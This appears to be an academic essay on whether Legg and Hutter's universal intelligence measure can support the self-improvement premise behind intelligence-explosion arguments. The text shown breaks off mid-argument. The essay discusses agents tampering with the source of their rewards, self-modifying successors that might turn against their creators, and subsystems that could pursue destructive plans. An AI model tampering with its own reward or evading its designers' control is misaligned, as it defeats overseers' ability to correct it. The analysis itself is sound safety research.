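# Intelligence measures that place the agent outside its environment, and whether they can support the self-improvement premise

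## The self-improvement premise and the Legg–Hutter measure

In artificial intelligence, an intelligence measure is a rule that gives any system a score, so that a chess program, a chatbot and a person can be compared on one scale. The best-known formal measure for machines comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) scores a rule for choosing actions by adding up how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones. A separate literature, on the dangers of advanced AI, relies on the self-improvement premise, which is the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine will repeatedly make itself or its successors more intelligent. Every step of this process involves a machine becoming "more intelligent", so the premise seems to need a measure of intelligence, and the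 question is whether one like Legg and Hutter's is suitable.

### Machines that design machines

The premise goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good expected ultraintelligent machines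 to design all the later ones, but declined to guess on what principles.

The reasoning has a small gap. A machine that far surpasses people at design can build something better than people could build, but that doesn't show it can build something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) closes this gap in *The Singularity*. He argues that a machine more intelligent than humans can design a machine more intelligent than the best that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, it is one of the machines that humans can design, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs, and to the next. Each step depends on greater intelligence bringing greater skill at design.

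The self-improvement premise does not require a program that edits its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic failure modes, describes the idea as a feedback process in technological development, which can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord counts as recursive self-improvement both a system that improves its own files and a system that builds an entirely new one, even where humans still do almost all the work. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces a stricter usage to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which self-improvement is recursive only when it expands the system's capacity to improve, so a gain in task performance alone does not qualify. The premise, then, covers both self-modification,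 where a system causes a change in its own code or goals, and the building of successors, which are separate systems.

Chalmers turned the reasoning into an explicit argument with three grades of machine. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are then:

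1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after there is AI+, there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is slower than many advocates expect. Each premise also holds only if no "defeater" intervenes. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention.

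Chalmers supports each premise differently. For the step to AI, he cites the prospect of emulating a human brain and the fact that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The step to AI+ depends on an "extendible" method of production, one that people can easily improve. Machine learning probably qualifies, but biological reproduction does not, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. The step to AI++ uses the 1965 argument. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Each system then creates a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ, and enough steps of that size add up to superintelligence.

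A difference of δ is a number, and one can only subtract one intelligence from another if intelligences have values. Chalmers is candid about this. The argument assumes that there is such a thing as intelligence and that one can compare it between systems, and it proceeds on the "simplifying assumption" that some measure assigns an intelligence value to arbitrary systems. Two stipulations narrow the kind of measure. Intelligence is to be a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, whatever goes on inside, and a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence. (Chalmers also gives a version without the word "intelligence", about any capacity that amplifies itself in a formally defined way.)

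Later models of the explosion have mostly worked around the assumption. In the standard equation that Ord examines, dA/dt = kA^r, A stands for an AI system's cognitive capability and goes to infinity in a finite time if the exponent r is above 1. Plotting the curve for a real system would require knowing what A is. Several recent models let A stand for computational efficiency, which avoids what Ord calls the "extremely thorny" business of measuring intelligence. They therefore describe an efficiency explosion, and an intelligence explosion has yet to be modelled.

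### One word, two senses

Without an agreed measure, the word "intelligence" may also change its meaning in the middle of an argument. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that this happens in the standard case for existential risk from AI, which they reconstruct from two premises. The first is the singularity claim, that people may well build a superintelligent AI and would then be unable to control it. The second is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. They think each premise is true on a charitable reading, but the two readings rely on different senses of intelligence. The singularity claim needs general intelligence, which is human intelligence with more of everything, including the ability to step back from a task and reconsider one's goals.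 The orthogonality thesis needs instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end, and they cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example. The argument is invalid if its premises use the word in different senses, and Müller and Cannon argue that one of the premises is false if both use it in the same sense.

An obvious remedy is to fix one exact sense of "intelligence" and keep to it. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) wants a single definition for a similar reason, that "more intelligent" should mean the same thing for two AI agents as for two people. Otherwise, two distinct concepts share a name. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that an existing sense, instrumental intelligence, is enough for both premises, because it is hard to name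 any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal. A machine that thinks about whether to change its goal will judge the change by the goal it currently has.

This reply seems to need a formal measure of instrumental intelligence, and Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is a better candidate than the charge might suggest. Müller and Cannon ask why AlphaZero, which is far better than any person at board games, is no threat to anybody, and consider the answer that its skill is too narrow. A narrow system would not score high on Legg and Hutter's measure, because a high score requires doing well across many kinds of environment. The measure is also absolute, in that a system's score does not depend on what other systems exist. An IQ score places a person relative to other people, and a relative score of this kind would be of little use for machines many orders of magnitude apart.

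A shared definition removes the ambiguity, but both premises must still be true of intelligence as defined. Some readers may count reflection on goals as part of intelligence, and the measure leaves this out because the agent's rewards come from outside it. The idea of a single scale has nonetheless lasted. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, places human-level AI and superintelligence on one continuum of machine intelligence, with the theory of universal AI describing its endpoint. The report lists recursive improvement as one of four pathways along that continuum, so current work still uses the scale and the self-improvement premise together.

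### Building the measure

Legg and Hutter begin with a sentence drawn from a survey of expert definitions: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula represents each part of that sentence mathematically.

The environment sends the agent an observation o₁ and a reward r₁, the agent responds with an action a₁, the environment sends o₂ and r₂, and so on. The history is the record of everything exchanged so far, o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂…. Rewards are numbers between 0 and 1 that indicate how good the agent's current situation is. The measure uses rewards instead of instructions, much as animal trainers use food, because some systems worth testing may not understand language.

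A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each next action for every possible history. For example, π(a₂ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the probability that the agent takes action a₂ after that history. Legg and Hutter put no other restriction on π, so it may describe a short program, a person pushing buttons on a keyboard, or a function that no computer could evaluate. The environment μ likewise gives the probability of each next observation and reward for every possible history.

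Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses the number of heads: 0, 1 or 2. A player who guesses right keeps both coins, for a reward of $1, and a player who guesses wrong gets nothing. The observation is the number of heads. With fair coins, μ assigns these probabilities:

| Guess | Chance of reward 1 | Chance of reward 0 |
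|---|---|---|
| 0 heads | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 head | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 heads | 1/4 | 3/4 |

A good policy here is very short. It guesses 1 with probability 1, whatever the history. If the coins might be biased, a better policy counts the heads and adapts. For instance, if each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, guessing 2 wins more often than guessing 1. Both policies are fixed rules in the sense of the definition. The counting policy changes its guesses as the history changes, but it always uses the same rule to map histories to guesses.

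An agent's score in a single environment depends on how early and late rewards are weighed. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a reward of 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every round. The quick agent leads 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the explorer leads 936 to 900 after 1,000. The usual solution is to discount later rewards by a constant factor, but any constant sets a horizon. A factor of 0.95 gives an agent that plans about 20 rounds ahead, and for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a factor by admitting only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. The value V(π, μ) is then the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ.

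The coin game as described breaks the restriction, since a player who keeps guessing keeps collecting dollars. Changing the prize for the nth guess from $1 to 2^(−n), as in other toy environments in the same paper, fixes this because the prizes then sum to at most 1. "Always guess 1" then has a value of 1/2, and "always guess 0" has a value of 1/4.

Legg and Hutter define the "wide range of environments" as the set E of every environment that keeps to this limit and whose probabilities a computer could calculate. These environments can involve chance, since a very short program can state the odds of fair coin tosses even though no program can predict the results. Because the set is infinite, the environments cannot all count equally, so Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that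 produces a given object on some fixed general-purpose computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. Each environment μ gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so every extra bit in its shortest description halves its weight, and ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth.

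The weighting is based on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits these four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test. The weights are meant to reward agents that make the simple guess when it is the reasonable one, even if it sometimes fails.

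Put together, the universal intelligence of a policy is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ in E. The repaired coin game contributes one term. Whatever its complexity, "always guess 1" earns twice as much from that term as "always guess 0", and neither earns much from environments in which success depends on paying attention. The policy with the highest possible score is AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which at every turn weighs each environment by its simplicity and its fit with the history so far, considers all the ways things might go, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run it, because no computer can calculate K.

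For the same reason, nobody can calculate Υ exactly, and Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition, not a practical test. Legg and Veness (2011) approximate it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They draw random programs in a tiny programming language, treat each as an environment, discard those that run too long, and average an agent's rewards over the rest. The sampling itself supplies the weighting, because each additional bit of length halves the chance of drawing a given program.

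The choice of reference machine is a harder problem, because it determines which environments count as simple and can therefore change how two agents rank. Legg and Veness expect AIXI to score well on any reference machine if it can first train on samples, but they think the choice is important for more limited agents. Any system that somebody builds is a limited agent, and so is its successor, so the choice can affect the comparisons that matter to the self-improvement premise. The weighting of environments is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts Υ as a scalar measure of performance in decision making but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weighting.

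### A fixed rule and a changing machine

Legg and Hutter check the formula against intuition by ranking some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low, and so does Deep Blue, the IBM computer that excelled at chess but could do nothing else. A basic learner ranks above both. It keeps a table of which actions were rewarded after which observations, takes the best-looking action 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise acts at random. This learner fails in an environment that rewards an action only when it differs from the one before, because its table doesn't record its previous action. Extending the table to cover the last two rounds fixes this. If the agent also looks two rewards ahead, it can learn to climb a playground slide, where climbing brings no reward and sliding down brings a large one. Each extension generally raises Υ.

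Each agent on this ladder is a different policy written by human designers. The self-improvement premise is about machines that would do this work themselves, by rewriting their own code or building another system. Υ assigns one number to a policy that may learn but does not itself change, and no environment in the sum can read or alter the code behind that policy. Can a machine's high score show whether it will go on to produce a machine with a higher score?

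## What separates the agent from its environment

Any answer depends on how Υ divides a machine from its world. Υ is a dualistic measure: it treats agent and environment as separate things that affect each other only through actions, observations and rewards. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this picture as accurate for a program that plays chess, Go or a video game. It is often false of machines in the real world, where the environment contains the computer that calculates the agent's actions. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, still typically treats the two as separate, according to *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025).

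### Five assumptions

The separation consists of five assumptions: nothing overwrites the agent's policy, the environment cannot respond to the agent's code, computation is free, the agent cannot be destroyed, and it cannot reach the source of its reward. They all show up in the probability of a history. Every factor in that probability comes either from the environment μ or from the policy π. For two rounds it is

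P(o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂) = μ(o₁r₁) · π(a₁ | o₁r₁) · μ(o₂r₂ | o₁r₁a₁) · π(a₂ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂),

and the value V(π, μ) is the expected total reward under these probabilities.

The same policy π supplies every action. If an event in round 3 of the coin game replaced the counting player's program with "always guess 0", the later actions would come from a second policy, but the formula has only one. An environment can imitate the damage by ignoring all guesses after round 3 and paying out as if each had been 0, but it would do so whatever program the player ran. No environment in the sum can make a change that depends on the existing program, such as correcting a bug in it. Assuming a fixed program is already unrealistic for some machines. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, mention space probes, which are too far from Earth for anyone else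 to check, repair or upgrade. They also point out that an environment that contains an agent might modify the agent's algorithm, causing it to take actions it never planned.

The factors for μ depend only on the history, so the environment responds to the agent's actions, not to its code. Two programs that would act alike after every history count as one policy and get the same score. In the real world, a company might inspect the code of two such programs and release only the one its engineers understand, but no environment in the sum can tell the two apart. Some of these environments do contain a copy of a particular program and could predict that program by running the copy, but the copy stays the same whichever agent takes the test.

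Everitt and colleagues illustrate what this leaves out with Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. An agent may take a closed box, or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. If the agent is an AI, the predictor may have read its source code, so that the same code influences both the prediction and the choice. Everitt and colleagues represent such a common cause with a hidden state, which can affect the agent's actions as well as its observations. A dualistic model has no such link. To write the problem as one of Legg and Hutter's environments, someone must first specify the probability of each payoff for each action, and those probabilities are what the puzzle is about. Taking one box pays far more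 on average if the choice counts as evidence about the prediction, but taking both always pays $1,000 more if the contents are fixed whatever the agent does.

The formula also has no term for time, memory or energy. The environment waits for each action, however long the agent takes to choose it. Some definitions do include such limits. The AI researcher Pei Wang, for example, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter call such conditions either superfluous or wrong. They argue that if limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition need not mention them. If they are not, and somebody discovers a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argue that nobody would rate a rat with human abilities above a human because its brain was smaller.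 Υ does reflect how quickly an agent learns from data, since an agent that needs many rounds to learn misses rewards in the meantime.

### The giant look-up table

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out the agent's inner workings because they want a simple and very general definition, and because in practice they care about how well a machine works. The philosopher Ned Block raised a well-known objection to judging intelligence by behaviour. In the Turing test, judges try to tell a computer from a person by typed conversation, and Block imagined a machine that passes by looking up each reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter concede that the same challenge applies to their measure. However, a table with a very high Υ succeeds in a huge range of environments, and that is enough for them, even if the table is absurdly inefficient.

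In the coin game, the counting player needs only a few lines of code. A table that plays the same way needs a row for every possible sequence of results, and with three possible results per round there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences after 20 rounds. If the table ended there and the player then guessed at random, it would risk less than a millionth of a dollar because the prizes in the repaired game shrink so fast, so the program and the table earn almost the same value.

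Others have wanted to rule such tables out. The computer scientist David Dowe, for instance, argues that the Turing test should also require a compressed representation of the subject matter. Legg and Hutter's refusal to exclude tables seems reasonable for their purpose of building powerful and flexible machines, since a user who only needs good guesses can use either player. The self-improvement premise, however, is about changes to the code, and the table could be much harder to change. A programmer can make the counting player give recent tosses more weight by editing a line or two, while the same improvement to the table might mean changing billions of rows. Υ gives both players the same score before the edit and does not measure how easy the edit would be.

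### Rewards out of reach

Each reward in the formula comes from a factor for the environment μ, so the agent can influence its rewards only by acting. Legg and Hutter see that this is artificial. Strictly speaking, a reward is an interpretation of the state of the universe, rather than something the universe gives out. In humans this interpretation happens inside the body, as when a hot object causes pain, which suggests that rewards should be part of the agent. But Legg and Hutter concede that if the agent had complete control over its rewards, their framework would become "meaningless". The perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward forever, which they suggest might be analogous to a human taking drugs. A more accurate framework would have an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the environment and rewards the agent. They include the goal system in the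 environment because this is sufficient for their purposes.

This assumption excludes only an agent that sets the value of r directly. It still allows some behavior that a designer would call cheating. An environment in the sum may give more reward for tampering with a scoreboard than for winning the game. Because reward defines the goal, tampering is then the correct strategy, and an agent that discovers it gets a higher Υ. A machine with access to its own code and hardware might be able to set r directly, because its reward signal is stored somewhere in the same world.

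In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) considers this possibility by imagining a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain. Its reward combines the state of its battery and body with rewards and punishments from a teacher. Hutter thinks the robot would probably not hack its reward system, because it would then die and receive little long-term reward, but he describes many questions of this kind as essentially unexplored. The robot's limbs and battery belong to its environment and can wear out or run down, but the formalism still places its brain outside that environment.

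### Death as missing probability

A policy is a mathematical function and cannot die, and in each of Legg and Hutter's environments another observation always arrives. The framework can still represent some of death's effects on an agent. To show that the intelligent choice is not always the successful one, Legg and Hutter describe a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the 13th note, an intelligent player will have noticed the pattern and will answer "Yes", but this time the questioner will pull out a gun and shoot. A player not intelligent enough to see the pattern may say "No" and live. The formula can represent the shot only as an end to the player's rewards.

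Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death more directly. AIXI considers every program that might be producing its observations, and some programs stop producing output at some point. No general method can identify all of these in advance, so AIXI has to work with probabilities that may sum to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. After a given history and action, that probability is

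L = 1 − Σ μ(o r | history, action),

where the sum runs over everything the agent might receive next. If nothing arrives, the agent has no complete history to respond to, and the interaction is over.

Suppose that an environment gives a reward of 2^(−n) in round n whatever the agent does, but each round carries a 10 per cent risk that nothing more arrives. The probabilities of the possible observations then sum to 0.9, and L is 0.1. The agent's total reward would be 1 without the risk, but its expected total with the risk is 0.9/2 + 0.9²/4 + 0.9³/8 + …, or about 0.82. Martin and colleagues prove that every policy keeps the same value if the missing probability leads instead to a permanent "death-state" in which the reward is always 0. This version has no missing probability, so Υ can include it.

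Because death always counts as 0, its appeal depends on the other rewards. An agent that knows its environment and receives rewards between 0 and 1 will avoid certain death if another action has positive value. If the rewards are all negative, the same kind of agent will seek death as the best result available. This is surprising because subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best. Martin and colleagues tentatively propose using the effect as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself until it became superintelligent. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

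AIXI also comes to underestimate a danger the longer it survives it. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to two environments that are identical except that one is safe and the other carries the 10 per cent risk. After 20 rounds, the risky environment's weight relative to the safe one has dropped to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so AIXI's probability that it is in danger has fallen from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent. The probability falls just as far if the danger is real, because the only evidence against safety would be AIXI's death. If AIXI stays away from a cliff, however, it learns nothing about whether the cliff is deadly and may go on believing that it is.

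Death in this sense is all or nothing. The environment can end the interaction, but it cannot injure the agent, corrupt part of its memory or leave it running with different code. A machine that makes a mistake while rewriting itself could suffer any of these.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, and he is clever enough to keep in mind every game he might be playing. He doesn't have to think about himself, because nothing in the game can change his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her thoughts are events in that world, and her brain is made of the same material as everything else in it. Demski and Garrabrant regard AIXI as a good theoretical model of agents like Alexei, and they know of no comparable model for Emmy.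 They list four features of embedded agents like her, each of which leads to a research problem.

Embedded agents have no well-defined input and output channels, which makes it hard to say what it would mean for Emmy to choose. Alexei can treat the game as a function and look for the button presses that give the best result, but Emmy's choice is a fact about her world, and she will make only one. Demski and Garrabrant show how this can go wrong with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent has its own source code and that of its world, and it looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking $5 pays more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

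The agent might try to prove the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0". If it proved this, it would take the $5. The part about the $10 would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. So a proof of the statement would guarantee its truth. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that such a statement has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, and thinking for longer doesn't help.

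Emmy is also smaller than her environment. Alexei can start with a complete list of possible games and cross out those that don't fit what he sees. Emmy can't store even one fully accurate description of a world that contains her, so the true description is never on her list. Demski and Garrabrant call this the problem of embedded world-models. Υ, by contrast, is defined on the assumption that computation happens outside the environment and uses no resources, so an agent can be larger than any world it meets.

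Embedded agents can also reason about themselves and improve themselves. This raises the problem of robust delegation, in which an agent wants to build a more intelligent successor that will help with its goals. The first agent decides exactly what to build, but the successor is more intelligent and might use that intelligence against it. The successor has to learn the goals of a less intelligent agent that may be inconsistent and easy to manipulate. The same difficulties arise when an agent makes a large change to itself. Under the self-improvement premise, machines would make such changes repeatedly, but a fixed π never has to make one.

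Finally, embedded agents consist of parts that can work against one another. An agent whose goal is to save the world may first need money and may set up a subsystem to earn it. If the subsystem's only goal is to make money, it may propose plans that seem harmless but would destroy the world to make more. An agent that searches through a large enough set of possible solutions may also create such a subsystem by accident. Demski and Garrabrant call this the problem of subsystem alignment. Υ depends only on the agent's actions, so an agent with conflicting subsystems gets the same score as a unified agent that acts the same way.

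The four features overlap. Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts. A world much larger than she is may also contain copies of her, which makes it unclear where her actions end.

### What the agent assumes about itself

Demski and Garrabrant call agents such as AIXI "dualistic", whereas here the word describes a measure. According to Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, AIXI "believes" that it is dealing with its environment from outside and that nothing there can overwrite its policy. This claim is about how AIXI calculates which actions to take, but Υ is defined for any policy, however it chooses its actions. Even a person has a value of Υ, although people generally know that they have bodies and can die.

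Some artificial agents that model themselves also have a score. In 2023 Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI as predicting its own future actions, whereas AIXI plans over all possible sequences of them. Self-AIXI keeps a weighted collection of policies that might be its own and gives more weight to those that have predicted its actions well. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to how people plan without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

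It is less clear how close Self-AIXI comes to AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports that the original proof of Self-AIXI's long-run optimality relied on unjustified assumptions, and gives a different guarantee for a version that sometimes explores at random. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI.

Self-AIXI still treats its policy and its environment as independent. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent called joint AIXI, which assumes that a single set of rules may generate both its actions and its observations. In this respect it reasons more like Emmy. Joint AIXI is also a policy, so it has a value of Υ too.

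In every environment that contributes to this score, however, the agent is outside the environment. AIXI's assumption that it is outside is therefore correct, and Emmy's assumption that she is part of the world would be wrong. No policy can score higher than AIXI, the ideal agent, so an agent cannot outscore it by knowing that it is part of the world. In a real robot, Emmy's assumption would be correct and AIXI's wrong, because the world would contain the computer running the agent's program.

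Criticisms of AIXI therefore need not apply to Υ, and fixing AIXI does not change Υ. Even if an agent had an excellent model of its own code, Υ would still test it only in environments that cannot alter that code. Changing this requires different environments. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) proposes a measure of this kind, in which the environment computes the agent and can modify it.

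## Learning, rewriting one's code and building a successor: what the measure registers

A defender of Υ can reply that self-improvement needs no special measure. When and how a program rewrites itself depends on its current code and what it has observed. The original code therefore determines how the machine will respond to every possible history, both before and after the changes. This mapping from histories to responses is a policy in Legg and Hutter's sense, so the machine has one policy and one score.

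### A program that rewrites itself

In a game where cycle k pays 2^(−k) for action 1 and nothing for action 0, a player who always chooses 1 earns 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Program A starts by choosing 0, then replaces its own code with "output 1" just before cycle 3. Program B never changes its code and follows the fixed rule "output 0 before cycle 3, then output 1". Both miss the prizes of 1/2 and 1/4 and win the rest, so each earns 0.25.

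A and B choose the same action after every possible history, in this game and in all others, so they have the same policy and the same Υ. This is true even though someone who read A's code before and after the change might say that A had improved itself, which nobody would say of B. A's score doesn't rise when its code changes, because the score already included every prize from cycle 3 onwards.

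Every self-rewriting program has a counterpart like B. A programmer can store A's code as data and write a second program that runs the stored code and edits it whenever A would have edited itself. The second program's own code never changes, but its actions always match A's.

The argument also covers random rewrites. Suppose A tosses a coin before cycle 3, installs "output 1" if the coin lands heads, and otherwise keeps choosing 0. A single policy describes this behavior by choosing 1 with probability 1/2 in cycle 3 and repeating that choice in every later cycle. The policy can repeat the choice because the history includes the agent's own actions.

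Orseau and Ring write a self-modifying machine as a series of policies, each of which outputs an action and the policy for the next cycle. In their simplest model, the environment responds to the actions but not to the policies behind them. Averaging over every series that might have led to a given history then gives an ordinary policy. Other models treat rewriting as an action that the agent chooses, and *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) notes that such a model reduces to the standard agent if only one policy is available. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) points out that, after a change, one must calculate an action's probability from the policy in force at that step, not from the initial policy. This is compatible with the one-policy argument, in which π stands for the whole process of acting and rewriting.

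The argument needs an unchanging process that runs whatever code the machine currently holds, and only the code, the history and fixed probabilities may affect the result. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) notes that in two earlier models the agent changes its program but runs on hardware it cannot alter.

Applied to people, the argument has the odd consequence that a child and the adult she becomes share one score, because if the first cycle is at birth, they are two stages of one policy. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly but makes mistakes that an adult would avoid, so the answer depends on whether intelligence is a present ability or, in the psychologist H. Woodrow's phrase, "the capacity to acquire capacity". Legg and Hutter settle on the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows, and Υ reflects this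 by counting rewards from the first cycle, so that early mistakes lower the score and fast learning limits the loss.

### Scoring a machine at one moment

The self-improvement premise requires a quantity that can grow. In Chalmers's version, each system exceeds the one before by at least δ, so the premise fails if the quantity stays the same from one system to the next.

The reward that a machine can still expect to collect does not track its improvement. For A this is 0.25 before cycles 1 and 3, but it falls to 0.125 before cycle 4 and 0.0625 before cycle 5, although by then A is playing perfectly. The total reward in each environment is at most 1, so each reward an agent collects leaves less to come, and the expected remainder shrinks towards zero however much the agent improves.

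Dividing by the most that any player could still win would correct for the shrinkage, and A's share would rise from a quarter to a half and then to 1. However, this share measures A's mastery of the one game it is playing. A program that had memorized a single game would also reach 1, and Υ was meant to measure success across many environments.

The snapshot score keeps that breadth. A tester freezes a copy of the system at some moment, with its current code and memory, and starts the copy afresh in every environment. Let h be the history up to that moment, and suppose that h settles what the machine has in memory. The copy then follows the policy

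π_h(a | h′) = π(a | hh′),

where hh′ means h followed by h′. In other words, the copy responds to a new history h′ as the original would have responded if h′ had come after h. The snapshot score is Υ(π_h). Legg and Hutter come close to this procedure when they discuss practical tests. A tester who works through environments from the simplest upwards, they note, must reset the agent each time, or it could cheat by learning how the tester lists them. A snapshot resets the agent to a later state instead of its first one.

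In the game above, the two quantities come apart:

| Moment | Reward still to come | Value of a copy started afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Before cycle 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Before cycle 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Before cycle 3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Before cycle 4 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Before cycle 5 | 0.0625 | 1 |

The scores in the last column rise, as the premise requires, but they are the same for A and B because a snapshot score depends only on the policy and the history. They rise between cycles 1 and 2, before A has changed its code, because a copy made at that point has one fewer 0 left to output.

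A tester could separate the two programs by erasing the copy's memory and keeping only its code. After cycle 3, A's code would then earn 1 in a new game and B's would earn 0.25. But the program that stores A's code as data would lose its improvements along with its memory, even though it had acted exactly like A throughout. An engineer could create or remove this difference by moving instructions from one file to another. In a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts could count as either code or memory.

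The distinction between learning and rewriting one's code is unimportant for many purposes. Hibbard points out that the standard framework already includes agents that revise their predictions from experience, so better prediction does not require self-modification. The distinction matters more to someone who thinks rewriting can take a machine further than learning can. The counterpart of A shows that learning has no such limit in principle, since a fixed program can imitate any series of rewrites. Any advantage of rewriting must come from needing fewer resources, such as time and memory, than the imitation does, and Υ does not measure those.

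A better result in one game also need not mean a higher snapshot score. The mirror image of the game rewards 0 instead of 1. There, A's original program earns 0.75 by winning the first two prizes, and the program "output 1" earns nothing. The rewrite therefore gains 0.75 in the original game and loses 0.75 in the mirror game, so the total stays at 1 if the two games have equal weight. A different rewrite, "start with 0, repeat an action that wins a prize, and switch if it doesn't", would help in both games. It earns 0.5 in the original game, where it misses only the first prize, and 1 in the mirror game, for a total of 1.5. On these two games at least, the measure registers a gain in intelligence when a rule that learns replaces a fixed habit, but not when another fixed habit does.

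Experience can even lower a snapshot score. Suppose the player who counts heads in the coin game has spent 100 rounds with coins that land heads 90 per cent of the time. A copy of this player will start a new game by guessing 2. That guess will win 81 per cent of the time if the new coins have the same bias, but only 1 per cent of the time if they favour tails just as strongly. An inexperienced player who guessed 1 would win that first round 18 per cent of the time. The copy also needs many rounds to unlearn its habit, and by then the prizes are tiny.

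No policy has a higher Υ than AIXI, and this includes a copy of AIXI that already has some experience. AIXI's snapshot score may therefore fall and recover as it learns, but it can never exceed its starting value. The weights in Υ describe a test in which the agent knows nothing about its environment beforehand, and AIXI starts with exactly the expectations that suit this test. What it learns about one environment helps it there but may mislead it in others. Real systems start far below AIXI and can acquire skills that are useful in many environments, so their snapshot scores have room to grow.

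### Changes from outside

So far the machine has made all its own changes. Now suppose the machine runs program C, which always outputs 0, until a technician replaces it before cycle 3 with the program "output 1". The machine earns 0.25, as A did. But unlike A's policy, C's doesn't include the change. It gives action 1 a probability of zero after every history, so it excludes what the machine does from cycle 3 on.

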